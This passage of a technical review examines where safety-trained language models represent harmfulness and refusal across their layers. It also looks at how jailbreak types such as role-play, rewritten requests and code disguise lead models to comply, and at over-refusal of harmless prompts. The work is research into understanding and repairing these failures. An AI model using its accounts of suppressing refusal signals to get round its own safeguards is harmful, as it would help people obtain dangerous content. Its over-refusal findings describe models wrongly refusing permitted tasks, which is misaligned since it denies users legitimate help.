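| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The MLPs' total writing increased in all six pairs, but the share in the final quarter of the network increased in only two. The median share rose from 29% to 33%, compared with 23% to 64% in the main comparison, so much of that larger shift may come from the chat template. This control weakens the claim that post-training alone moves refusal writing to the end of the network. It doesn't cast doubt on the late concentration in normal use, because plain text is an unusual input for a chat model.

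Some models also start writing refusal evidence well before the final quarter of their layers. Weng and colleagues found that the MLPs' harm-selective writing was reliably above zero over runs of consecutive layers, including layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 14 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the Qwen model, refusal evidence was therefore already growing eight layers before the layer where Howard and colleagues first saw "sorry" at the top of the ranking.

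### The jump at the start of the answer

In models that reason before they answer, researchers can compare positions in the text as well as layers. Weng and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched on. The MLPs' total harm-selective writing was weak at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose sharply to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.9. Probes could detect harmfulness at every position tested, though less well in the middle of the reasoning than at its boundaries.

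Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can recognise harm throughout its reasoning but wait until the answer to write a refusal. RES can't show whether the model also waits to decide. It measures support for words that open a refusal, and in the middle of a reasoning trace the next word usually continues a sentence about the request. A model that had just written "I must decline this" in its reasoning could have a low RES at the next token and a high one at the start of the answer. A probe trained on reasoning tokens to predict whether the model will refuse would better test when the outcome is settled.

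### Refusal before it takes the form of words

A vocabulary readout favours late layers because it detects refusal only once the information lies along directions that the output matrix turns into refusal words.

In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the MLP at layer 15 combines several signs of harm and, if they are strong enough, adds a vector u to the residual stream. The output matrix maps u to zero, so no word's score changes yet. The MLP at the last layer detects u and adds 12 to the score of "sorry". The logit lens shows no sign of refusal until the last layer, so refusal appears to originate there, even though layer 15 determined whether the model would refuse.

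Normalisation can also give an MLP a high writing score for removing unrelated content. Suppose a stream has a refusal component of 1 and an unrelated component of 10, so that refusal makes up about 0.10 of the vector's length. If an MLP removes 8 from the unrelated component, the share rises to 1/√(1² + 2²), or about 0.45. After rescaling, the refusal component is 4.5 times as large, although the MLP added nothing to it.

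An intervention can test whether earlier layers matter in real models, and Weng and colleagues report one in their appendix. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones. While the model processed one request, they replaced the attention outputs at a few layers with those from the paired request, which changed the refusal score at the end. They then repeated the replacement while resetting the MLP outputs at selected, mostly later layers to their values from the original run. For example, if the replacement changes the score by 10 without the reset and by 3.5 with it, the reset has removed 65% of the effect.

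| Model | MLP layers reset | Relative depth | Effect removed, harmful outputs in harmless request | Effect removed, harmless outputs in harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14–18 | 0.45–0.58 | 64% | No clear effect to remove |
| Qwen3-8B | 21–23 | 0.60–0.66 | 65% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 32–35 | 0.68–0.74 | 82% | 87% |

The models' full replies also changed. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests in normal runs, 58 when it received attention outputs from harmful requests, and 16 when the researchers also reset the MLP outputs. In a separate comparison on new prompts, resetting attention outputs at the same depths removed much less of the effect than resetting MLP outputs did, and in two of the three models it increased the effect.

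All the MLP layers in the table come before the final quarter of the model, where most of the refusal writing occurs under normal conditions, according to the lens. Qwen3-8B allows a direct comparison because a randomly chosen control set included three of its last four MLPs. Resetting those three removed about 30% of the effect, less than half as much as resetting the three MLPs at layers 21 to 23. If the lens scores measured each layer's importance for refusal, resetting the late set should have removed more than resetting the earlier one.

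The reset test doesn't locate refusal precisely. In Gemma-4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed almost as much refusal as resetting the selected set, and in Llama the two sets shared three of their five layers. Changing a middle layer also changes the input of every layer after it, so earlier resets have more opportunity to have an effect. Weng and colleagues chose the MLP layers by looking for refusal writing in the layers after those where attention best revealed harm, so the design partly determines the order of the two stages.

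In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the selected MLPs removed only 11% to 19% of the effect, so the attention changes mostly reached the output by another route. In the other three models, the results suggest that MLPs between about 45% and 75% of the network's depth help turn information about harm into a refusal, before the last layers produce most of the support for the refusal's opening words.

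## How do the layer profiles differ between model families, sizes and training stages?

Harmfulness becomes linearly decodable at a similar relative depth across model families and sizes, but the relative depth of the layers that give the best refusal directions varies a lot. Studies often change the prompts or the probe along with the model, so it is hard to tell which differences come from the models.

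### Onset in the first tenth of the network

The most direct comparison of onset layers comes from the three-class test by Zhou and colleagues, in which a linear SVM had to tell jailbreaks, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts apart in ten chat models. In Llama-3 8B, its accuracy was 75.8% after layer 0, then 85.6%, 91.1% and 99.6% after the next three layers. If the onset is the first layer with accuracy above 95%, it is layer 3 here, at a relative depth of 3/31, or 0.10. The same calculation gives these results:

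| Model | Number of layers | Onset layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna 13B | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B (two versions) | 32 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Every onset falls in the first tenth of the network, but the table doesn't show clearly whether size matters. Llama-3 70B passes 95% accuracy two layers later than Llama-3 8B, but earlier as a fraction of network depth. Among the Llama-2 models, the largest passes first by both measures, but only at this threshold. At 97%, the onset layers of the three models are 2, 2 and 3. The margins are also tiny. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 450 prompts, and if so, two more correct classifications would have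 moved the onset of Llama-2 13B from layer 2 to layer 1.

Relative depth may also be the wrong scale for such early layers. If a linear classifier succeeded in any model once attention had run three times, the onset would always be layer 2, which is a relative depth of 0.06 in a 32-layer model and 0.03 in an 80-layer one. Harmfulness would seem to become decodable earlier in the larger model only because that model has more layers after that point.

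The differences between families depend on the classifier. After layer 0, the SVM scored 98% in Falcon but only 39% and 32% in the two Mistral versions. The small neural network scored 97% to 99% after layer 0 in all ten models, so it could already decode harmfulness at that layer in every family.

Changing the measure shifts the onset much more than changing the model family does. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mohammad and Bayazıt put the average onset at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for social stereotypes (relative depths of 0.19 and 0.58, with layers numbered from 1 to 32). An onset layer means little unless the paper also states the classifier, the threshold and the kind of prompt.

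### Signals across depth in Llama and Qwen

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to map harmfulness signals in seven Llama and Qwen chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last token's activations at every layer. Each probe was a neural network with 100 hidden units, which can learn curved boundaries, so the results don't strictly measure linear decodability. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless examples were 1,000 sentences about happy home life written by an OpenAI model.

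In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probes did poorly on the embeddings, improved sharply after the first layer and stayed strong through the last layer. Scores generally rose and became steadier with depth, and the AUC was nearly perfect in the deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues single out the layers 50% to 70% of the way through the models in their discussion. Those layers separate the prompts well, but they don't stand out on the curve for Qwen3-4B. The researchers also built a detector that combines layers that have a high AUC and don't respond too similarly to one another. Of the 38 layers it uses across six models, 26 are in the first half of the network and only six are between 50% and 70%.

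They added text to the harmful captions, such as a statement that the content is fictional, and measured the share that each layer's probe still flagged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when this text came before the caption, probes on early layers still flagged the captions, but probes on deeper layers missed many of them. Text placed after the caption mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers.

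The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu and colleagues conclude that size affects a model's sensitivity to these additions more than it affects the overall pattern. The comparison is fairly clean because both models have 28 layers. The layer-by-layer results cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model appears only in a table of computing requirements and in a general statement that detection accuracy exceeds 90%.

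A layer can have a lower detection rate and still encode harmfulness. The probes were trained only on captions without additions, and the rate is the share of harmful captions that score above a fixed threshold. If the added text lowers the scores of harmful and harmless captions equally, detection falls even though the two classes remain just as separable. New probes trained on both classes with the additions would show whether the deeper layers lose the signal.

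Liu and colleagues also argue that late layers override earlier safety signals. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the cosine similarity between the activations of original and altered prompts was stable over roughly layers 5 to 13, but fell below 0.6 after layer 25 for role-play and similar rewrites. This is weak evidence for an override, because late layers prepare the next word. Activations would diverge there for any two prompts that call for different opening words, even if neither involved safety. More relevantly, such rewrites reduced refusals by 41% but the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%.

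The average drift was almost the same in both families for which they report it. They defined drift as one minus the cosine, averaged over all layers:

| Change to the harmful prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text added before | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Text added after | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Role-play and similar rewrites | 0.26 | 0.26 |

This close agreement suggests that drift depends more on the text than on the model. Text added after the prompt may cause the most drift simply because it comes right before the position where the researchers read the activations.

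The training data are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues tested their combined detector on a mixed set that included tweets and descriptions of harmful behaviour. Their reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts for each of the six models. It was trained to separate explicit captions from cosy home scenes, so it may have learned to treat anything other than a home scene as harmful. The layer profiles of probes trained on the same data may therefore reveal little about harmful requests in general.

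### Where the best refusal directions come from

Arditi and colleagues provide a second measure of depth, for refusal rather than harmfulness. In each of 13 chat models, they computed a candidate refusal direction at every layer and template position. They ranked the candidates by how much ablating them lowered the odds that the model would begin its response with a refusal, using 32 harmful prompts. The chosen direction also had to induce refusal when added to harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers.

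| Model | Selected layer | Number of layers | Relative depth | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 0.65 | Fine-tuning |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 0.55 | Fine-tuning |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 0.59 | Fine-tuning |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 0.78 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 0.65 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi 34B | 37 | 60 | 0.63 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 0.59 | Preference optimisation |
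| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 0.52 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 0.45 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 0.67 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 0.27 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 0.39 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 0.32 | Preference optimisation |

The median relative depth is 0.59, but the selection rule favours the middle of the network. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because directions there may lie close to the output vectors of words such as "I", and ablating one of those would only stop the model from producing the word. The exclusion is reasonable for their purpose, but the table can't show whether a later direction would have had a stronger effect.

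The limit may have determined which layer was selected for Qwen 72B, since that layer is one below the highest allowed. In the other 12 models, the selected layer is at least four layers below the limit, so the best permitted direction wasn't simply the latest one. The other two conditions may still have removed later candidates. For example, Llama-3 70B's direction only just met the requirement to induce refusal.

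Size has no consistent effect in this table. The selected layer is at a smaller relative depth in the largest Llama models than in the smaller ones, while the largest Qwen model has the latest selected layer of all. In three models with 80 layers, the selected layers are 21, 25 and 62, so a layer number from one large model can't be carried over to another.

The depth of the selected layer correlates more closely with the type of safety training. In the six models that learned from example replies (fine-tuning), the selected layers lie at depths of 0.55 to 0.78, with a median of 0.64. In the seven that learned from comparisons between replies (preference optimisation), they lie at 0.27 to 0.67, with a median of 0.45. But all the fine-tuned models are Qwen or Yi and all the others are Gemma or Llama, so any other difference between these families could explain the gap.

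In all five Llama models that appear in both tables, the refusal direction comes from a layer at least a quarter of the network deeper than the onset of the harmfulness signal. Arditi and colleagues ablated each direction at all layers, so the selected layer is the one where the difference of means gave the most effective direction. The model may have begun to form a refusal earlier, so this gap doesn't measure the delay between recognising harm and deciding to refuse.

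### What changes between base, chat and distilled models

Post-training has little effect on how well probes can detect harmfulness in blunt requests. Zhou and colleagues found that probes were about as accurate on base models as on chat models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with two safety-trained versions, using 300 AdvBench requests and 300 Alpaca instructions. The researchers trained new linear probes at each layer, after rescaling the activations so that small values in early layers couldn't hide a separation. The probes still separated the two kinds of prompt easily, even though the models' replies differed in safety. This shows that safety training preserves the distinction, but not that the base model represents harm itself, because wording alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca well.

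In Zhou and colleagues' t-SNE plots, a clear boundary between harmful and harmless prompts eventually appeared in most chat models but never in base models. Post-training may increase the difference between the two kinds of prompt relative to other differences, such as topic. That would make the separation visible in a plot without improving a classifier that was already near its maximum. This explanation would also fit Weng and colleagues' finding, in 18 pairs of base and chat models, that post-training strengthened refusal writing without systematically improving the probes.

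*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether probes transfer between training stages. It trained probes on chat models to detect text that resembles harmful completions, then applied them to the corresponding base models without retraining them. The AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.717 in Mistral and from 1.000 to 0.700 in Llama. The paper concludes that the signal partly exists before safety training and that safety training amplifies it.

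The drop could also mean that post-training rotated the direction the probe uses. If activations vary equally in all directions, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the gap d by cos θ. Mistral's drop in AUC corresponds to a fall in d from 2.2 to 0.8, which would take a rotation of about 69°. The study of base models and their successors found rotations of 17° to 35° for safe and unsafe prompts, and its unchanged probes kept working on both chat models and distilled reasoning models. A 35° rotation would lower Mistral's AUC only to about 0.90, so it doesn't easily explain the whole drop, although the two studies detect different things and real activations don't vary equally in all directions. New probes trained on the base models would show whether the signal in those models is actually weaker.

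Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. Their classifier passes activations through a small learned encoder and draws two flat boundaries around the safe examples. They measured its average accuracy over 14 categories of harm at several layers and calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and depth. A value of 1 means accuracy rises from each measured layer to the next, and 0 means no trend.

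| Model | Rank correlation with depth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | 0.66 | −0.05 to 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | −0.21 | −0.79 to 0.56 |

Only the two Qwen3.5 models allow a comparison of training stages, and the confidence intervals for their correlations overlap widely. By a standard approximation, the correlations differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is at most weak evidence of a difference. A rank correlation also ignores the size of changes in accuracy. Accuracy varied by about three percentage points between layers of the same model, compared with about eight between models.

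Another set of results from Uehara and colleagues is a reason for caution about the base model. Twelve harm categories can be compared between the base and instruct versions at layer 32, the last layer. For the first seven in alphabetical order, the classifiers' scores on the two versions differed by at most one point. For the other five, they scored 5 to 16 points lower on the base version. Nothing about the categories obviously explains this alphabetical split, so it may reflect a difference between batches of experiments.

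In safety-trained models, harmfulness isn't always easiest to decode at the last layer. In Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, average accuracy peaked at layer 30. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) found that single-layer probes worked best in the middle layers, with an average F1 of about 79%, and worse at the last layer. The peak may therefore shift towards later layers after instruction tuning, but this isn't established.

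### Comparisons that are still missing

The layer profiles come almost entirely from open-weight models with 1 to 80 billion parameters. None comes from a closed frontier model, because only the developers of those models can read their activations. Closed models plausibly have similar profiles, since the patterns are similar across small and medium-sized open models, but differences in scale and training could change the profiles.

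There is also little evidence on *mixture-of-experts* models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many and send each token through only a few of them. These models still have a residual stream, so the same probes would work. Uehara and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but only at layers 20 and 24, so their results can't show where a signal begins. Liu and colleagues list such models as an open question.

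A controlled test of size would keep the pre-training data, post-training, prompts and probe the same while changing only the number of parameters. *DANGERLENS* (2026) partly does this by giving Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters the same additional training, on responses to 1,000 paired examples, with three training runs at each size. But its main internal measurements average over relative depths from 0.45 to 0.90, which hides any change in onset or peak. The Llama-2 results cover a wider range of sizes, but the prompts are so easy to classify that all three models approach perfect accuracy within four layers. Testing matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests at every layer of such a series would make any difference between sizes easier to detect.

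## What happens across the layers when a model wrongly complies or wrongly refuses?

When a model wrongly complies or wrongly refuses, harmfulness and refusal no longer coincide, so they can be studied separately. A model that complies with a harmful request may have missed the harm or recognised it without refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these two failures call for opposite remedies. If the model misses the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it recognises the harm but still complies, the step between recognition and reply needs repair. The researchers tried to distinguish the two failures with a probe but withdrew the result. Similarly, when a model refuses a harmless request, its activations may mark the request as harmful, or something else may trigger the refusal.

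### Two accounts of jailbreak trajectories

Hoffend (2025), a student posting on the forum LessWrong, measured activations in all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 300 test cases covered five categories, one of them jailbreaks, with 60 cases each. Each case had a baseline prompt, a variant with harmful intent and a paraphrase of the baseline. Hoffend used the cosine distance, d = 1 − cosine, between activations at the end of the prompts, and subtracted the effect of mere rewording:

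signal = d(baseline, variant) − d(baseline, paraphrase)

For plain harmful requests, the signal grew from about 0.002 in the first layer to about 0.35 in the last. It peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13% by the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked near layer 66 and then fell by 51%. One explanation Hoffend considers is that the model detects jailbreaks in its middle layers and its late layers override that detection.

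Mohammad and Bayazıt describe jailbreaks as the category whose cosine with the harm direction rises most steadily. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cosine crossed their threshold at layer 7.4 on average, compared with 14.2 for direct harmful requests. *Monotonicity*, the share of layer-to-layer steps in which the cosine rises, was 0.83 for jailbreaks, the highest of seven harmful categories, and 0.49 for harmless prompts.

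### Why the accounts disagree

The monotonicity figure is compatible with a late fall, because it is the share of steps that rise, however large the falls are. If the curve for Hoffend's model rose at every step up to layer 66 and fell at every step after that, its monotonicity would be 66/79, or 0.84. Mohammad and Bayazıt do report that the average cosine keeps rising from layer 8 to the end, but that average covers all kinds of harmful prompts.

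Their detector gives better evidence that late layers don't lose much of the information about harm. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 96.3 in OLMo2-7B using only the last layer and 96.5 using the best single layer. If much of the information were lost, an earlier layer should have done clearly better. In *NeuroBreak*, probes on disguised requests also did best in later layers. WildJailbreak shares source material with the detector's training data, but the full detector's F1 fell only from 98.4 to 95.7 on the 412 prompts least like that data.

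The baselines explain more of the conflict. In the jailbreak example that Hoffend prints, the baseline is the same request without the jailbreak text, so the signal measures the effect of that text rather than harmfulness. For plain harmful requests, the baseline is a harmless request on a related subject. If the model answers that baseline and refuses the harmful variant, its late layers prepare different opening words and the distance grows. If it gives the same kind of reply to a request with and without the jailbreak text, the distance shrinks. Both of Hoffend's curves could arise this way without any loss of harm recognition.

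Cosine distance can also fall while the difference between two prompts stays the same. Suppose two activations share a component of length 2, and one has an extra component of length 1 at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is 2/√5, so their cosine distance is 0.106. If later layers increase the shared component to 3, the similarity becomes 3/√10 and the distance falls by 51% to 0.051, although the extra component hasn't changed. Shared growth would affect plain harmful requests too, so it can explain the contrast only if the difference between those requests and the baseline also keeps growing.

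Both methods remove the length of the activations, so normalisation alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of direction may contribute. Mohammad and Bayazıt fit a new harm direction at every layer, so their cosine can keep rising even if the information moves to a different direction. Hoffend uses no harm direction, so any difference between the prompts affects the measure. The models also differ in size, and Hoffend's handwritten jailbreaks may differ from those in public datasets. Applying both measures to the same prompts in the same model would show how much each factor matters.

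Neither study isolates successful jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt label prompts by their harmfulness, regardless of the model's reply, and Hoffend lists the link to jailbreak success as an open question. Even after a 51% fall, most jailbreak signals remain above their early level. Hoffend classed 286 of the 300 cases as having a clearly stronger signal after layer 50 than in the first layers, so these include at least 46 of the 60 jailbreaks.

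Neither source is strong. Hoffend's post covers one model and had no formal review, though Hoffend acknowledges its main gap, which is that it tested no harmless prompts in jailbreak format. Mohammad and Bayazıt's workshop paper covers four model families but has reporting problems beyond those already described. For example, they claim a lead of 2.5 to 3 points over guard models on the 412 prompts, but their table shows a lead of 0.9 points over the best one.

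The early onset that Mohammad and Bayazıt report for jailbreaks could also come from format, since the table gives no onset for harmless prompts. They explain the steady rise by saying that the intent of a jailbreak becomes clear gradually. This explanation fits poorly with an onset about seven layers earlier than for direct requests. It also confuses position in the text with depth in the network, because the last token can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer. The idea that late layers generally erase recognition of jailbreaks therefore has little support.

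### Different attacks, different failures

An average over jailbreaks can hide differences between attack types. Chua and colleagues compared three types in Llama-3.1-8B, using only prompts that succeeded. They measured harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal after it, in the template. At layer 27 of 32, the signals formed three patterns:

| Attack type | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
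|---|---|---|
| Role-play | High | Low |
| Rewritten request | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

In role-play attacks, the model seems to recognize the harm without this changing its reply, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. In code attacks, the model seems not to recognize the harm. Rewritten requests are harder to classify. Their low harmfulness signal suggests that the model missed the harm, but rewriting may also make a request milder, in which case the signal is partly right. Their refusal signal was high, yet the model complied, so at least for these prompts, a strong projection on the refusal direction at layer 27 wasn't enough to produce a refusal.

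Chua and colleagues also report that recognition returns once the model starts writing its harmful reply. This evidence is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. They computed the harmfulness direction for replies by subtracting average activations on harmless replies from those on harmful ones, so harmful text should score high on it almost by construction. They also plotted each attack type at the reply token where its signal peaked.

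In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) kept only pairs in which the model refused a plain request but complied with an attacked version of the same request. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Activation along the refusal direction remained substantial in the middle layers even when the attack succeeded.

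Yin and colleagues traced this to *attention heads*, the units that work in parallel within an attention module. Attacks suppressed some heads that respond to plain harmful requests, mostly in early layers, and strengthened others, mostly in middle layers. The researchers defined the two groups by whether attacks lowered or raised their activation, so only the groups' locations are informative.

The signal that persists after an attack may represent harmfulness rather than refusal. The study's refusal direction for Llama-3 comes from layer 12, and in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar near that layer. The result therefore suggests that the model still recognizes harmfulness under attack, but it doesn't show that the model was still preparing to refuse.

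Other evidence points to the middle of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that successful attacks activated different features from failed ones in layers 10 to 20, and that attack trajectories diverged most at layer 15. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model that skips some layers to save computation, and restored one layer at a time on WildJailbreak prompts. When layer 18 ran only while the model wrote its reply, 50.0% of replies were harmful, compared with 21.9% when it also ran while the model read the prompt. At least in that model, part of the failure arises before the model starts its reply.

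### Wrong refusals

A model can refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words even when a harm probe gives those prompts low scores. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied alarming words and harmful content separately. The model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. The probe's average score was 0.23 for harmless prompts with alarming words and 0.98 for harmful prompts, with or without such words.

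The 0.23 average includes the 41% of prompts that the model answered. Even if those all scored zero, the refused prompts would average at most 0.23/0.59, or 0.39. So these refusals don't seem to come mainly from falsely recognizing harm, at least as this probe measures it. Alarming words seem to influence refusal in some other way.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied a different error, in which a model refuses a legitimate task because of the text it has to process. For example, it may refuse to translate a sentence about a dangerous subject. They compared final-token activations for refused and answered prompts on five tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

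To measure how clearly prompts form groups, they used the *silhouette score*. It compares a prompt's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. When the researchers grouped prompts by task, the score peaked at 0.45 at layer 12 of 32. When they grouped prompts within each task by whether the model refused, the score peaked later, at only 0.17. In a larger set with 12 tasks, refused and answered prompts for the same task were about half as far apart at layer 12 as prompts for different tasks. Wrongly refused prompts thus shifted slightly within their task's group rather than moving to a region shared by refusals across tasks.

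These distances would mostly reflect the task anyway, because all prompts for a task share the same instruction wording. A probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. A small shift can also affect the reply more than a large one, so these distances don't show what determines refusal.

Probes that separated wrongly refused prompts from answered ones became more accurate into the middle layers, while probes that separated wrong refusals from correct ones were almost perfect from the earliest layers. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the high early accuracy may come from differences in wording, since the two kinds of refused prompt came from different datasets. All 48 wrong refusals in the main set came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

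They also compared the direction from answered prompts to wrong refusals with the direction from answered prompts to correct refusals. At layer 17, the cosine similarity was 0.41, which they describe as partial overlap. But both directions start from the same group of answered prompts. If the averages of the three groups were equally far apart, the angle between the directions would be 60° and the cosine 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. A value of 0.41 is therefore not evidence of a shared refusal component.

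Their claim that wrong refusals vary more by task than correct ones holds mainly for Llama. The table shows how much of the variation between task-specific directions a single direction could capture:

| Model | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that attention heads in late layers commit the model to refusing. They tested this by replacing one head's output with its output from a prompt that the model answered. The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, changed only 3 of 49 wrong refusals into answers. None of the 15 heads they list changed any of 10 correct refusals, but a head that changes 20% of such refusals would still change none of ten about one time in nine. Late heads also have an advantage in this test because few layers remain to counteract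 the change. Maskey and colleagues themselves treat the result as a sign that refusal is distributed over many components.

The model may have correctly recognized harmful content before these refusals. Some of the texts were harmful, and the model's mistake was to treat translating or classifying them as harmful too. Refusing a harmless question because it contains one alarming word is a different error, but a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

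### Reasoning models that begin with "Okay"

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, applied the logit lens to DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which are Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on text from the larger R1. When the models were given harmful requests, words such as "Sorry" lost rank in the last layers while "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top, both for replies that eventually refused and for replies that turned out harmful. In the final layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45.

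Yang and colleagues describe this as late layers overriding safety representations. A simpler explanation is that these models begin nearly all their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", whatever their final reply. Refusal words drop in rank in both groups, so the drop can't explain why some replies are harmful, and late-layer refusal words are a poor predictor of the outcome in reasoning models.

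Yang and colleagues also projected activations onto refusal directions from related chat models and averaged the results over all layers. The reasoning models' activations stayed partly aligned with those of the chat models while processing a harmful prompt, but this alignment dropped at the first word of the response. In the Llama-based model, it also dropped on harmless prompts. The directions came from attention heads chosen for how much they affected the scores of "I" and "Sure" as opening words, so some drop is likely whenever a model starts with "Okay".

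*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found the drop at the end of the reasoning instead. In models with poor safety results, the score from a refusal probe on the last layer stayed high during the reasoning and fell at the last few tokens before the visible answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The two studies differ on when the signal falls, but both suggest that the model had detected the harm.

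Changing the start of the reply gives stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues made the models begin with the word "Safety", the share of harmful replies on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in the smaller Qwen-based one. The word may have prompted the models to reassess the request, but they could clearly still use what they had read.

The researchers then trained a single vector to take the place of such a word. It worked much better on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks:

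| Model | Plain requests (AdvBench), before and after | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8B | 35.0% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 23.2% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | 50.3% → 2.5% | 52.7% → 24.9% |

*Share of harmful replies in Yang and colleagues' experiments.*

When these models comply with plain harmful requests, they therefore seem to represent the harm without it changing the reply. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often interfere earlier, by disrupting that representation. This fits the code attacks in Chua and colleagues' study but not the role-play attacks, which left the harmfulness signal high. Some of the remaining jailbreaks may push the model towards compliance more strongly than one vector can offset.

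## At which layers does swapping activations change whether the model refuses?

*Activation patching* copies activations at a given layer from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes, to test whether the reply depends on a signal at that layer. Swaps at tokens just after the harmful part of a request have the most effect between the early and middle layers, while swaps at the last prompt token have the most effect in late layers. The method itself would produce part of this pattern in any model.

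### How a patch works

Swapping activations requires two prompts, ideally of equal length and differing in a single word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a pie. Researchers run the model on one prompt, the *source*, and store its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, the *target*, but overwrite the activation at a chosen layer and token with the stored one. Every later layer computes with the replacement, so any change in the target's output is due to the swap.

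A common measure of the output is a simple refusal score, "Sorry" minus "Sure" at the last prompt token. The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 means it moved the score all the way to the source run's value. A negative effect means the patch moved the score away from that value.

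Suppose the score is 8 for the harmful prompt and −6 for the harmless one. If a patch from the harmful run into the harmless run raises the score from −6 to 1, the effect is (1 + 6)/(8 + 6), or 0.5. "Sorry" then scores higher than "Sure", and the model will probably refuse to explain how to make a pie. With an effect of 0.4, the score would have reached only −0.4, and "Sure" would still score higher. A large effect on the score therefore doesn't always change the reply.

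Patching an activation from a harmful run into a harmless one tests *sufficiency*, whether that activation is enough to cause a refusal. Patching in the other direction tests *necessity*, whether a refusal depends on the activation being replaced. For example, if the harmful prompt scores 8, the harmless prompt scores −6, and patching in a harmless activation lowers the harmful prompt's score to 5, the effect is (5 − 8)/(−6 − 8), or 0.21.

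Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results for the same activation. If two groups of attention heads each send enough information to cause a refusal on their own, each group is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other still works when one is missing. If the model refuses only when both groups respond, each group is necessary but not sufficient.

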